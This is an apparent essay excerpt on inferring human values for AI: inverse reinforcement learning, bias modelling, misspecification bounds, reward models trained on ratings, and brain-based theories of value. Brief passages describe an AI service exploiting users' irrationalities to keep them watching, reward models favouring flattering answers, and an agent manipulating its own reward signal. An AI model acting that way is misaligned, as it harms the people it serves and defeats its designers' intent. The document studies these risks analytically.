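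*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which errors the formula tolerates. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality still infers rewards with the right optimal policies, provided that in every situation the person takes the best actions more often than any others. The exact frequencies don't matter. The assumption that people are perfectly rational tolerates no errors. Boltzmann rationality is therefore an improvement, but it can't handle Ines's case, because she takes the worse option most of the time.

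An observer could also consider what Ines says. *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, a post from the same series as Shah's definition, suggests assuming that what people say and what they do should mostly reflect the same values, with rules for cases where they conflict. Its author didn't know of any work that tried to resolve such conflicts. Writing a rule for Ines would require deciding whether her diet or her breakfasts represent her better, which is another normative assumption.

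### Building temptation into the formula

The alternative is to put systematic errors into the formula. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for a bias called hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies the value of a reward that is *d* days away by

1 / (1 + kd)

where *k* measures how impatient they are. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow counts as only $55, so the person would rather have $100 today. But $100 in 30 days counts as $3.23 and $110 in 31 days as $3.44, so for dates a month away the person would rather wait for the extra $10. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind. This can't happen with the discount factor γ of ordinary reinforcement learning, because each extra day shrinks both amounts in the same proportion.

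Evans and colleagues distinguished between naive people, who don't foresee that they will change their minds, and sophisticated people, who do. Their examples take place in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a moment later. Suppose the doughnut shop gives 6 and then −4, and the café gives 1 and then 4, so the café is better overall. With k = 1, a diner who is five steps from the doughnuts and seven from the café values them as follows:

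| Where the diner is | Doughnut shop | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6/6 − 4/7 = 0.43 | 1/8 + 4/9 = 0.57 |
| At the doughnut shop's door | 6/1 − 4/2 = 4 | 1/3 + 4/4 = 1.33 |

A naive diner sets off for the café but goes into the doughnut shop on the way. A sophisticated diner knows this would happen and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The program then considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience and random noise, and calculates how probable each one is given what the diner did. If the diner sets off towards the café and ends up eating doughnuts, either they chose almost at random or they are naive. If they are naive, they must value the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them. A diner who takes the long route may have been avoiding temptation, or may have been walking to the noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

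In one case, the diner eats doughnuts on two trips and reaches the café by the long route on a third. The program assigned a 59% probability to the diner preferring the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the diner prefers doughnuts, and could account for the long route only as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people saw earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then rated explanations of the two routes. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 people saw one of the routes without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and their three most common kinds of explanation were also the three most probable according to the program. In a third,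 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% thought the diner preferred the café.

The reported margin of error on the 54% was 7 percentage points, which includes an even split, so the result doesn't show that most people would favour the café. It suggests, though, that people don't simply assume someone prefers whatever they choose most often. Agreement with onlookers is also a weak test of whether an inference is correct, and Evans and colleagues themselves wanted to find a different standard. Their program treats impatience as an error because they decided that it should. Somebody who thinks a pleasure today really is worth more than one tomorrow would separate the diner's values from their mistakes differently.

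Still, their approach can help show what Ines wants. If she sometimes takes the back stairs to avoid the kitchen, an observer who allows for temptation can infer that she would rather not eat the doughnuts. Researchers have since modeled other errors in the same way, such as the memory failures in *More Than Irrational*.

A bias that the observer knows about can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of someone near a dangerous hole with a reward on each side of it. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards, but an over-optimistic person risks heading for the larger one, which shows the observer which it is.

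### Learning the biases instead

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and assuming the wrong bias can be as bad as assuming none. Shah and colleagues described a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and finishes late. An observer who attributed the delay to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and an AI that believed this might delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

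They therefore ran experiments on learning how people plan, using twelve kinds of simulated people. The table shows the average share of the available reward that an AI would obtain using the rewards each method inferred.

| Method | Average reward obtained |
|---|---|
| Network that assumes people are optimal | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Network that learns the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
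| Network that learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Exact planner that assumes people are optimal | 71.9% |

Learning the planner was better on average, but not for every type of simulated person. For those who were both overconfident and noisy, the network that assumed Boltzmann rationality obtained 84.1%, compared with 79.2% for the one that learned from known rewards.

Shah and colleagues were unenthusiastic about their own results because they thought the benefit of learning was much smaller than the harm from using a neural network, which plans only approximately. The exact planner beat the networks when the simulated person was optimal, but that comparison favours it because it is already the right planner for such a person. Across all twelve kinds of simulated people, the exact planner did worse than both learning methods. The later system by Schwarzer and colleagues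 doesn't model the planner, but it needs correctly labelled examples.

### When the formula is slightly wrong

Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed formula and how people actually choose. Some mismatch is inevitable, so it matters whether a small one causes a small or large error in the inferred values.

In a 2017 essay on inverse reinforcement learning, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans gave examples of how a wrong model of human error leads to wrong conclusions about what people want. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed infers that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their password, an observer who doesn't account for forgetting infers that they like resetting it.

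Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a procrastinator with nine days to finish a tedious task. Doing the work lowers the person's utility by 1, finishing it brings a reward *R*, and finishing early is slightly better than finishing late. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but the simulated person waited until the last day. After six days, an observer who assumed the person was rational apart from random noise was very confident that *R* was less than 1, meaning that the task wasn't worth doing. After the person finished it, the observer's estimate of *R* rose only to about where it had started, because the whole sequence now looked like noise. An observer who also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that the person didn't care.

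Small errors in an observer's model of a person can matter more when the person pursues distant goals. Suppose Ines spends 99 days on dull revision and takes an important exam on the hundredth. An observer who thinks she enjoys revision predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. An observer who knows she is revising for the exam could predict all 100, but a few small mistakes about how revision leads to exam success would bring the score below 99. A method that chooses between explanations only by their predictive accuracy would then prefer the one that is wrong about her values.

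One might reply that we could infer Ines's goal from the details of how she revises. Steinhardt and Evans thought this was reasonable, but pointed out that a model that describes the underlying mechanism better doesn't always predict better. For example, language models at the time that ignored the tree structure of grammar predicted the next word more accurately than models built on it.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions can vary continuously, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when the formula is arbitrarily close to the person's real behaviour. The reward's squared error can be more than half the largest possible. They measured the formula's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

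For example, suppose the observer sees Ines set her thermostat to 23.417 degrees and infers that she likes warmth. Suppose also that people who love the cold, and only they, are strangely attracted to settings within a millionth of a degree of 23.417. This range is so narrow that the attraction hardly changes their overall behaviour, so a formula that leaves it out is almost exactly right. But an observer who uses that formula will misread Ines, because her setting is a strong sign that she loves the cold.

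Hong and colleagues thought such cases were unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur at exactly the actions that the observer happens to see. They also proved a more hopeful result, which requires behaviour to respond to rewards in a regular way. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further mustn't make the action attractive again. The technical condition is called strong log-concavity, and under it

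expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

where *c* is a positive constant that measures how strongly the condition holds. If c = 1 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.02. So under this condition a better formula lowers the limit on the error.

The guarantee can still be very weak. Hong and colleagues give a limit on the divergence itself for a person who is more short-sighted than the formula assumes. With four possible actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a true discount factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.99, that limit is 720, which is too large to be useful. They also found a simple navigation task in which the condition fails.

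Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging. When they simulated people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control over events, or were still learning the task, small errors in the formula produced small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and tried to infer the pad's position from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so assuming they flew skilfully could give the wrong position. Hong and colleagues started with a model of a nearly perfect pilot and gradually mixed in a model trained on the ten players. The inferred position became more accurate as the mixture came closer to the players' real behaviour.

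This is good evidence for simple tasks, but the test conditions were favourable. The observer had only one number to infer, and every change to the model moved it directly towards the truth. In practice, a researcher might correct one bias and leave another that had been cancelling it out.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) is much more pessimistic, concluding that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. Skalse and Abate objected to how Hong and colleagues measured the error in the reward. Doubling every reward leaves a person's preferences unchanged but can produce a large squared error. Two reward functions can also be extremely close by this measure, yet rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead used a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies the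 same way. They also objected that Hong and colleagues assumed that the data point to a single best reward function, which is false in most real cases, and didn't establish whether log-concavity normally holds. Hong and colleagues had acknowledged both limitations.

The choice of measure matters a lot when a preference barely shows in behaviour. Suppose Ines prefers the apple by 0.01 and β = 1, so she takes it 50.25% of the time. A formula that is wrong by half a percentage point can then make the doughnut look better by 0.01. The squared error in the gap is only 0.0004, but the inferred ranking is reversed.

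If Ines really is almost indifferent, the reversal barely matters to her, and the squared error is the more sensible measure. But her behaviour would be the same if she preferred the apple by 1 and her choices were a hundred times noisier, with β = 0.01. The reversal would then matter to her. So we can't tell how serious the error is without knowing β, which is part of the model of her mistakes.

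An observer also has to know how much a person discounts the future. Suppose Ines uses a discount factor of 0.9 and takes a reward of 1 now over a reward of 2 after ten periods, because the later reward is worth only 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70 to her today. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.99 would conclude that the later reward is smaller than 1.11. In 2022, Skalse and Abate proved that none of the standard formulas guarantees the right optimal policy when the observer has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about what the person's actions lead to. They found this surprising, because researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Skalse and Abate expected a small error in it to lead to roughly the right policy, but hadn't proved this.

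These results probably shouldn't worry someone inferring the position of a landing pad. They matter more for a friendly AI, which would maximise the inferred rewards in circumstances very different from those in which it learned them. Hong and colleagues measured errors in the reward itself because they couldn't put a general limit on the harm those errors could cause. Any small disagreement between the inferred and true rewards could lead to a large loss in some environment.

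### Scoring the answers of language models

Developers of language models use the same formula when they train on human ratings. Raters see two answers to a question and pick the better one. A second network, called a reward model, then learns to give each answer a score *r* so that

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who proposed it in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β = 1. If raters choose a flattering answer over an accurate one eight times in ten, the flattering answer scores higher by ln 4, the same margin as in the doughnut example. The raters might all prefer the accurate answer if they had time to check the facts, but the scores can't reflect that.

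The formula also treats all the ratings as if they came from one person. Suppose 60% of raters like short answers and rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, while 40% like detail and rank them B, C, A. Nobody records which group each rater belongs to. If every pair is compared equally often, the results are as follows:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 60% |
| A against C | A wins 60% |
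| B against C | B wins 100% |

No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three results. The best-fitting scores reproduce each answer's overall share of wins, which is 60% for A and 70% for B, so B ranks first. The model predicts that A would beat B only about 42% of the time, although 60% of the raters prefer A. Without C, A would have ranked first, so the winner depends on which other answers the developer includes.

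Combining comparisons from different raters can also hide how strongly they feel. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B by 1, and 30% prefer B by 10. Suppose also, for simplicity, that their utilities are comparable and that each rater is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. A then wins about 51% of the comparisons and gets the higher score, although B is better by 2.3 on average. The formula fits each rater but not the raters as a whole. Recording more about the raters would help separate the two groups, but the developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

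### Predicting choices accurately

Researchers have trained large models, such as Centaur, on the choices people make in psychology experiments. If such a model could predict Ines almost perfectly, the observer wouldn't need a crude formula to describe what she does, but better predictions alone might not solve the problem.

But a perfect predictor would only provide what Christiano assumed in the easy goal inference problem, a table of what a person would do in every situation. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model can predict the smoking very well without identifying what the person values.

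A predictor could still help in more modest ways. An observer could compare its predictions with those of the Boltzmann formula to find the situations where the formula goes wrong. The observer could also run experiments on the predictor that would be tedious for Ines. These might show, for example, that she would choose the apple if she ordered a day ahead, but the doughnut if she chose on the spot. This would rule out any planner that can't produce such reversals. The observer would still have to decide whether the order or the choice on the spot shows what she wants.

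### Learning weaknesses before values

Modelling people's errors well also carries a danger. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, consider an AI that has its own goals and needs people's cooperation to achieve them. If it knows what people value but not how they err, it has to offer them something they want. If it knows only how they err, it can't deliberately offer them anything of value, so it can get its way only by exploiting their mistakes.

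They illustrated this with a simulated video service that chooses one of 1,000 new videos for a user each day. The service's only goal is for the user to watch the video to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to preferences, such as genre, and five that work on irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The probability that the user finishes a video is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R measures how far the video is from the user's preferences and Δ_p how far its tricks are from the ones that work on the user. The user gains 10 − 100Δ_R² from watching, compared with 0 for doing something else.

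| | Δ_R² | Δ_p² | Chance of finishing | Gain to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good video with few tricks | 0.05 | 0.60 | 52% | +5 |
| Poor video with effective tricks | 0.20 | 0.05 | 78% | −10 |

In this example, a service with complete information about the user would show the poor video. In the simulation, users of such a service finished about 77% of its videos and ended up worse off by about 2.4 on average. Users of a service that always chose the video closest to their preferences finished only about 46%, but gained about 3.

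A service given information about people's preferences and one given information about their irrationalities were equally good at getting people to finish videos. The service given preferences did less harm at first. But as it learned which tricks worked, it showed videos that suited its users less well, and its results approached those of the service given full information. So information about people's values protected them only temporarily from a service that wasn't designed to benefit them.

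The simulation illustrates the argument more than it tests it, because Gorman and Armstrong built in the assumption that tricks have no value for the user. They do cite a field experiment on a recommender system, which found that people sometimes clicked more because they couldn't find what they were looking for. A system that counted clicks as value would have made their search harder.

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI should learn values directly, instead of learning people's biases and then inferring their values from their behaviour. This counts against the bias-aware methods, at least for an AI that can act on what it learns before it has finished learning. An AI that used Evans and colleagues' approach on Ines would have to learn how easily doughnuts tempt her to work out that she would rather have the apple. But learning her values directly requires some source of information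 about them other than her choices.

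## Looking for values in the brain

Ines's choices come from her brain, so an observer who could read it might find out what she values before habit and temptation affect what she does. In a 2012 post on LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser suggested that people may break the axioms of expected utility theory because several systems in the brain value options separately and all influence the choice. One of those systems might contain something like a utility function. If people would, on reflection, reject the other systems' influence, an AI could extrapolate from that one alone, which would make coherent extrapolated volition much easier.

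### Three ways of valuing an option

Muehlhauser took his account of the brain from a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, which describes three systems.

The model-based system works out where each action would lead, judges how good the outcomes would be and picks the best action. This is close to what an expected-utility maximiser does. But the number of possible futures grows quickly with each step ahead, and *The algorithmic anatomy of model-based evaluation* (Daw and Dayan, 2014) describes the computational challenges as severe.

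The model-free system avoids this work by storing one number for each action, which reflects how well the action has turned out before. After each attempt, the number moves part of the way towards the latest reward:

new value = old value + η × (reward − old value)

where η is the learning rate. Suppose a rat has learned that pressing a lever is worth 1, because pressing brings cheese. Somebody then poisons the cheese, so that eating it is worth −1. Even if the rat discovers elsewhere that the cheese is poisonous, the stored number stays at 1, because the system keeps no record that the lever leads to cheese. If the rat goes on pressing and eating with η = 0.1, the number falls to 0.8 after the first poisoned meal and drops below zero only after the seventh.

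Real rats can behave either way. After moderate training, they press a food lever less once experimenters make the food unappealing, but after long training they keep pressing. Moderately trained rats also keep pressing if their prelimbic cortex is damaged, so the division between planning and habit has at least some physical basis.

The Pavlovian system triggers built-in responses, such as approaching anything that predicts food. *Values and actions in aversion*, by Dayan and Seymour, describes these responses as a powerful but inflexible endowment from evolution. In 1986 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger gave chicks food that receded when they approached it and came nearer when they backed away. The chicks couldn't learn to run away from the food to get it.

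Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, modelled a similar failure in pigeons. A key lights up before food arrives, but the pigeon gets no food if it pecks the key. Pigeons still peck it, though less than they otherwise would. In the model, food is worth 1 and pecking is worth nothing, but the lit key pulls the bird towards pecking. With one typical setting, a bird that has finished learning holds back with probability

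p = 1 / (1 + exp(−5[(1 − ω) − ωp]))

where ω is the weight of the Pavlovian pull. The pull grows with the amount of food the bird has come to expect, which is why *p* appears on both sides. With ω = 0.2, the bird holds back about 95% of the time, and with ω = 0.8 it holds back a little under 40% of the time.

An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the second bird likes pecking more than eating. Knowing about the pull could let the observer recover the value of the food, the kind of gain Muehlhauser hoped for. Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who break a diet for a cream bun may feel a similar pull, which looks like impatience because it draws them towards whatever is within reach. So Ines may take the doughnut because of this pull rather than hyperbolic discounting, and evidence from her brain might show which explanation is right.

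### What an AI would lose by keeping one system

Muehlhauser cautioned that nobody yet knew how the three systems combine to produce a choice, or whether the model-based system uses anything like a coherent utility function.

He also passed on a warning from Yudkowsky, who distrusted such a convenient answer. Yudkowsky imagined designers keeping only the coherent system, and then somebody jumping up and saying, "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" One commenter applied this worry to themselves, saying that their thinking was often borderline sociopathic, but that their empathy and inhibitions made them take even abstract ethical problems to heart.

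Another commenter pointed out that natural selection has acted only on the combined behavior of the systems, so there is no reason to trust any one of them alone. For example, deliberate planning might put far too much weight on winning arguments, and do little harm only because automatic sympathy usually restrains it. An AI that kept the planning and dropped the sympathy would then pursue an exaggerated version of something the person cares about.

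Habits may be the safest part to ignore. Dayan and colleagues report that animal experiments fit the assumption that planning and habit share the same goals and differ only in the information they use. If so, the rat with the poisoned cheese has an outdated estimate rather than a second set of values, and an AI that ignored its habits would lose little. Ignoring the Pavlovian system may be riskier. If part of a parent's tenderness towards a crying baby is a built-in response, an AI that treated such responses as noise would miss that part.

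Planning also has to get its values from somewhere. A planner can work out that a lever leads to cheese, but not how good cheese is. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox in *Where does value come from?* In a video game, the program awards the points, but in nature nothing outside the animal scores its actions. The taste of an apple is only a sensation until the animal evaluates it. If emotional or built-in reactions do some of this evaluating, the model-based system doesn't contain a complete utility function for an AI to extract.

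Juechems and Summerfield propose that people and animals keep track of how far they are from several internal targets, and that an action is rewarding to the extent that it brings them closer overall. Suppose Ines is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food. Her total distance from the two targets, measured in a straight line, is √(4² + 3²) = 5. One unit of water reduces it to 4.24, and one unit of food reduces it to 4.47, so she prefers the water. After two units of water, she prefers the food. Her choices change, but the ranking of her internal states stays the same, since a shorter distance is always better.

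That would make a utility function easier to find if the targets stayed fixed, but Juechems and Summerfield think people also form new ones, for things such as status or a career. A student who decides to become a lawyer then judges how she spends her evenings by whether it helps her get into law school. An AI that read her brain before the decision would find different targets from one that read it afterwards, and neither reading would show whether choosing law was a mistake.

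### Wanting and liking

One of Muehlhauser's readers worried that his proposal accounted for what people want but not for what they like. If people get much of their fun from instinctive behaviour, an AI that served only their plans might build a world they want now but won't enjoy later. Muehlhauser answered that people would, on reflection, want minds that take pleasure in getting what they want. Perhaps many would, but this solves the problem by changing what people enjoy to fit their plans, and one could equally well propose changing their plans to fit what they enjoy.

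Neuroscientists also distinguish wanting from liking. According to the theory of incentive salience, an animal may like the taste of sugar because of its past experience, but how much it wants sugar also depends on its present bodily state. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a forum post, describes an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge. They taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to keep away from it. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made them need salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although they had never enjoyed the salt.

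Most research on value in the brain concerns wanting. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defines value by its role in choosing between options and deliberately leaves out pleasure. An AI with a perfect reading of this kind of value would know what moves Ines to act, but not what she would enjoy.

### How separate the systems are

Several of Muehlhauser's readers doubted that the brain divides neatly into three systems, and later work partly supports them. In the salt experiment, the rats' Pavlovian attraction changed as soon as their needs did, without relearning. That flexibility was supposed to distinguish planning from the two simpler systems.

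Planning and habit also overlap. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task to tell them apart. People choose between two options, each of which usually leads to its own second stage but occasionally to the other option's. Suppose Ines picks the first option, lands by chance in the second option's usual stage, and wins. A model-free learner would pick the first option again because a win followed it. A planner would switch to the second option because it leads to the winning stage more often.

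Daw and colleagues also looked at prediction errors, which signal the gap between the reward a person expected and the one they received. These signals appear in the ventral striatum, a structure deep in the brain that neuroscientists had closely associated with model-free learning. The researchers found that model-based planning influenced the signals too. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes reflective and reflexive choice as two ends of what is likely a spectrum.

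The distinction remains useful for explaining behaviour. But Muehlhauser's plan would require an AI to take the output of one system without the others, and that output may not exist separately anywhere in the brain.

### A common scale

Even if the systems can't be separated, they might feed into one scale on which the brain compares everything, which neuroscientists call a common currency. Sripada summarises brain-imaging evidence for it from the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. Activity in both regions rises with the expected value of what people are offered, for goods as different as food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes, and it predicts how people trade some of these goods for others.

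*Common Sense in Choice* (Shuster and Levy, 2018) provides further support. People in a scanner chose between a safe option and a lottery, which they either saw or heard. A program trained to estimate the lottery's value from brain activity on the visual trials could also do so on the spoken ones, and vice versa. The signal therefore isn't just a response to a particular image or sound.

Brain activity that seems to track value might instead track salience, which is how much something attracts attention and causes excitement. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points out that better rewards are also more salient. The two are therefore hard to separate in a study that uses only rewards. Punishments can help, because a severe one is highly salient but has low value.

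Hayden and Niv (2021) raise a similar doubt about single neurons in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. The orbitofrontal cortex lies just above the eyes, and many researchers regard it as the main place where the brain represents value. Some of its neurons fire more for better options, but others fire less, and most show no relation to value. If an experiment has only three or four options, neurons that merely identify each option will sometimes, by chance, appear to rank them by value.

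They proposed a stricter test. If neurons encode value on a common scale, their response to two new stimuli that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should resemble their response to a different stimulus that promises 0.2 ml. In *Is the whole the sum of its parts?* (2025), participants bid for foods and other consumer goods, and valued bundles at less than the sum of the separate items. This complicates the test, at least for people, because an experimenter can't assume in advance what a bundle's value should be. The result is still compatible with a common scale, since a second snack may really be worth less than the first.

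Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, reject a universal scale. In their example, a university must choose between a candidate with a strong research record and poor teaching ratings, and one with a weaker record and better ratings. The candidates can be compared as researchers or as teachers, but Walasek and Brown deny that there is a further scale of academic quality on which the difference in research could outweigh the difference in teaching. They admit that it's hard to prove that no common scale exists, and argue instead that many puzzling choices make more sense without one.

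### Values that change with the alternatives

A utility function has to give an option the same number whatever the alternatives are. Many signals in the brain don't do this. In a 1999 experiment that Hayden and Niv describe, neurons in a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Some other studies have found more stable signals.

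Neurons can fire only so fast, so they may rescale their responses to suit the range of options available. An observer who knew the rescaling could then work backwards to a stable value, much as a photographer who knows a camera's exposure can work out how bright a scene was. Hayden and Niv prefer a simpler explanation: the neurons signal the result of a comparison, in which case there may be no stable value to recover.

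People's judgements show the same dependence. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* reports an experiment in which people learned how much various options paid and later rated them from 0 to 100. Options that paid 50 on average got different ratings depending on whether 50 was the best payoff in its group or the middle one.

Different ways of measuring value can disagree too. The choice and price reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found have parallels in other species. According to *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* (2015), rats, monkeys and humans often value options differently when they decide how much to pay for one than when they choose between several. But *Choose, rate or squeeze* (Lopez-Persem, Rigoux and colleagues, 2017) found that the values people revealed by choosing, by rating on a scale and by squeezing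 a grip were largely consistent. When measures do conflict, a neuroscientist looking for the neurons that encode value first has to decide which measure those neurons should match. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* notes that researchers have hardly discussed how this decision affects the signals they find.

### Choosing without values

The brain may often choose without calculating values. *Does the brain calculate value?* (2011) calls this the comparison-only view. Hayden and Niv give an example from reinforcement learning, in which a learner adjusts its tendency to take each action without storing what the actions are worth. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The learner may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so that it always takes the third action. No other choice would bring more juice, but these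 tendencies don't show that the fourth action is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

An experiment from 2015 suggests that people sometimes learn to favour one option over another without learning the value of either. Participants learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. Later they had to choose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones. They tended to pick the losing option, presumably because they had learned to favour it over its partner. Somebody who had learned the options' values would have picked the one that sometimes won.

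Sripada replies that such a learner still relies on value. Its tendencies change because of a reward signal that adds up food, safety and other goods on one scale, so it uses a common scale during learning, even if it doesn't when choosing. This is a good defence of his theory, but it is less help to someone trying to read Ines's values from her brain. By the time she chooses, her brain may retain the tendencies she learned but not the reward signals that produced them. An observer would have to record those signals as they occurred, and would still not know how she values outcomes she has never experienced.

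The disagreement hasn't ended. *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a shift in the field from seeing values as stable towards seeing them as something people construct in context. It leaves open whether choice always requires a single combined value.

### What a brain reading could settle

Even so, evidence from inside the brain can rule out explanations that behaviour can't. In theory, a planner that ignores every reward can reproduce all of Ines's behaviour. But if recordings showed her brain predicting the consequences of each breakfast and comparing them, that planner would be a poor description of how she decides. Recordings might also show that her temptation to eat the doughnut comes from a different process than the comparison does, which an observer who saw only her choices would have to guess.

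But separating the processes doesn't show which of them expresses her values. In the pigeon model with ω = 0.8, the food contributes about 0.2 towards holding back, and the lit key contributes about 0.3 towards pecking. Dayan and colleagues count the food as the bird's interest and the pecking as misbehaviour. Somebody else could accept every measurement and the same equation, but say that the bird values both eating food and pecking at signs of food. The first description seems sensible for a pigeon, but when a parent decides to let a crying baby settle by itself and keeps going to it anyway, it is much less obvious that the automatic response is the mistake.

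Hayden and Niv describe a related difficulty they call the neuroeconomic relativity problem. To show that certain neurons encode value and not merely preference, an experimenter needs a case where the two differ. In some experiments, drawing people's attention to an item makes them choose it more often, seemingly without making it worth more. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes along with the choices. This may mean that the neurons track preference, or that attention changed the item's value after all. To tell which, the experimenter would need a measure of value that doesn't depend on choice, which is what the neurons were supposed to provide.

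Sripada's definition avoids some of this difficulty. If value is whatever quantity the brain uses to compare options, researchers can look for it like any other mechanism. But the smoker who wants to quit may still assign cigarettes a high value in this sense, and an AI that maximised that value might supply more of them.

Muehlhauser proposed separating values from errors by keeping whatever people would endorse on reflection. This is a reasonable normative assumption. But reflection probably relies heavily on deliberate planning, so the model-based system would largely determine which outputs count as values, including its own. One of his readers expected reflection to reject most of what all three systems produce. If so, no part of the brain would hold a finished utility function, and an AI would have to get one from the reflection itself.

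## From everyday preferences to a ranking of world-states

Wherever an AI looks for Ines's values, it will find that she compares short descriptions of things. When she weighs the post abroad against her current job, she thinks about the salary, the city and how often she would see her family, and ignores almost everything else in the world. But the AI has to rank complete world-states, most of which nobody has ever imagined.

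Preferences about single features can leave almost all pairs of worlds unranked. Suppose again that a hundred yes-or-no features describe a world, and that Ines can say for each feature which answer is better if everything else stays the same. Her answers rank two worlds only if one is at least as good as the other on every feature. For two worlds picked at random, the probability of this is about 2 × (3/4)¹⁰⁰, which is less than one in a trillion. Her answers don't rank any other pair, because each world is better in some respect. With just two features, having the post and having her family with her, the only unranked pair is the post without her family and her family without the post, which is also the choice she is most likely to need help with.

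### Experiences, world-states and histories

The designer also has to decide what kind of thing the function ranks. Some people argue that Ines can only care about her own experiences. They say her decisions depend only on what is in her mind, so she must be choosing between experiences she expects to have. On this view, someone who dies to save others does it for the satisfaction they feel in their last few moments.

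Peter de Blanc, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered this argument in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*. Ines calculates in her mind, but she can base the calculation on anything in the futures she predicts, including how many people will be alive after her death. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow either kind of function.

A commenter gave an example in which the two kinds disagree. Your best friend is dying, and you can choose one of two pills. Pill A cures him, but you will believe for the rest of your life that he died. Pill B lets him die, but you will believe he recovered and moved away, and you will sometimes hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. The table gives three possible utility functions for this choice, along with a version of pill A that works slowly.

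| What happens | Function over your experiences | Function over the final world-state | Function over the whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill A cures him at once | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pill A cures him after a year of pain that leaves no trace | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pill B lets him die | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first function favours pill B, and only the third counts the year of pain. In everyday life the first two rarely conflict, because people who believe a friend is well are usually right. An AI that could control what people believe would often face cases where those two functions conflict.

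Another commenter objected that an agent knows the world only through its senses, so any function it can calculate must take sense data as its input. The calculation does need sense data, but that is no reason to choose pill B. You can predict from the evidence you have now that your friend will die if you take it, and you can act on that prediction even though your later experiences will contradict it.

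### When the world-model changes

A function over experiences does have the technical advantage of staying defined when an agent changes its theory of the world. Other functions depend on the agent's ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave the example of an agent that believes in classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, its new model may not contain atoms at all. The agent can't score any state of the new model until somebody translates its utility function.

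De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. An agent could avoid it if its goal referred only to its own inputs. The goal of AIXI, a theoretical agent, is to maximise the numbers arriving in its reward channel. But designers want an agent to change the world, and an agent whose goal refers only to a signal may manipulate the signal instead.

His own method uses a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's states. The map can be uncertain, so φ(t | s) is the probability it gives to old state *t* as the counterpart of new state *s*. The utility of a new state is the average utility of its counterparts:

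U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

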